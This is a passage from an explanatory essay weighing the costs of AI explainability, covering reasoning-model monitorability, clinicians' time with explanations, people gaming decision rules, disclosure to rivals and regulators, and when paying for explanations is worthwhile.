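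The tax could rise if leading models can increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reports, because developers would then have less reason to pay for written reasoning except as a means of oversight. OpenAI has released test data and code for measuring monitorability and plans to publish results for its future reasoning models, which should help others track how much monitorability they get for the money.

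### People's time

Few experiments time the same decision with and without an explanation. In one of the best, Sayres and colleagues (2019) had ten eye doctors grade retinal photographs for damage from diabetes. The doctors worked without help, with a model's predicted grades, or with the grades and explanatory heat maps. Both kinds of help slowed them down but improved their detection of serious disease, from 79% of cases alone to 87.5% with the grades and 88.7% with heat maps as well. But heat maps made them less accurate on healthy patients, and for most cases gave no benefit beyond the grades. Grading became faster as the experiment went on, most sharply with heat maps, so part of the delay came from getting used to them.

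The form of an explanation also affects how quickly people can use it. Lage and colleagues (2019) timed people as they used sets of rules to predict or check an answer. People took longer with more complex rules, and having to learn new terms slowed them more than seeing familiar terms repeated.

If reading an explanation takes 30 seconds, loan officers at a bank that handles 1,000 applications a month spend a little over eight hours a month reading explanations. If they read them only for the 400 applications the bank refuses, they spend less than three and a half hours. Thirty seconds is a short time to add to a loan decision, but it would be too long for a system that has to act within a second, such as a car's brakes. An engineer can still use explanations of the braking system after a drive.

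Building an interpretable model also takes analysts' time. Rudin accepts that it can require significant effort and knowledge of the field, and that many organisations have nobody trained to do it. She argues that in high-stakes uses, a flawed model costs more than the analysts' time. This is plausible, but she gives no figures, and neither do Adadi and Berrada for their claim that explainability is expensive.

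### Rivals and people who game the system

New and Castro warn that disclosing how a system works lets people manipulate it. Website owners who knew what Google's early search ranking rewarded filled their pages with hidden text to move up the results. Rudin replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed. For example, people should have to become better borrowers to improve their credit scores.

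Explaining a decision can help people improve or help them game the system, depending on which inputs the decision uses. An applicant who pays off debt because of a counterfactual explanation becomes a safer borrower. But if a bank scored people by how often they charge their phones, because careful people do so regularly, applicants could raise their scores without becoming more careful. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) studied this problem in Kenya with an app that paid people according to how they used their phones. Decision rules that allowed for how easily people could change each behaviour worked better than ordinary ones. Gaming is therefore a real drawback of explanations, but designers can reduce it without keeping the rules secret.

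New and Castro also fear that rivals will copy disclosed software. If a model is simple, one explanation can be enough to copy it. The refused loan applicant could get approval by raising income by 20, cutting debt by 16 or working for another 2⅔ years. Each change adds the missing 0.8 points, so the weights are 0.8/20 = 0.04 for income, −0.8/16 = −0.05 for debt and 0.8/2⅔ = 0.3 for employment. A rival who knew that the bank used a linear formula could work out the entire approval rule from one letter. Even without knowing the 0.8, the rival could work out the weights' proportions, which is enough to copy every decision. One letter would reveal very little about a complex model.

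A regulator doesn't need to publish what it learns. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyses oversight in which a regulator relies on a simple description of a model because the full model is too complex or its maker wants to protect it. EU law also lets a supervisory authority or court examine trade secrets on an applicant's behalf.

Makers of language models already limit what they disclose. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning and withheld the original text, while several of Anthropic's newest models left the reasoning out by default. OpenAI cited competitive advantage among its reasons when it first hid the text in 2024. Companies clearly expect to lose something by disclosing the reasoning, though their behaviour doesn't show how much.

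A company's loss from disclosure can benefit others. If courts replaced COMPAS with three free rules that work equally well, its maker would lose income, but the courts would save the licence fee. Society would lose only if companies then stopped developing useful systems. New and Castro predict that companies would invest less, and Rudin concedes that lawmakers could reduce industry's participation by banning black boxes too broadly, but neither side measures the effect.

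### The cost of doing without explanations

Monitoring takes time and money too. The Swedish mammography trial took almost five years. A bank that tests its decisions by lending to a sample of refused applicants has to absorb the losses. If 8 of 40 default at a loss of 6 thousand each, the test costs 48 thousand, less the interest from the other 32 borrowers. Audits by group require reliable data on outcomes for every group. Each major change to the model means paying for some of this work again.

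Faults that monitoring finds late add to the cost. Rudin mentions an air quality model, used by Google during the 2018 California wildfires, that rated the air as good for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. New and Castro expect companies to prevent such faults because mistakes cost them money, and give bank lending as an example. But a bank has only a weak incentive to prevent wrongful loan refusals, because it doesn't see which refusals were wrong.

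An explanation pays for itself if

chance that it reveals a fault early × months saved × harm per month > cost of the explanation

Suppose a bank would pay 10 thousand for an analyst's work on explanations, and a hidden fault would cost it 20 thousand a month. If the work has a 10% chance of revealing the fault a year sooner, the expected saving is 0.1 × 12 × 20 = 24 thousand, and the bank should pay for it. If the chance is 3%, the expected saving is 7.2 thousand, and the bank should spend the money on more testing instead.

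Companies can easily find the cost of the analyst's work in their accounts, but hardly anyone has measured how likely that work is to find a fault or how many months it saves. Companies could begin to estimate both by recording, for every fault they find, whether an explanation or a test revealed it and how long it had been there.
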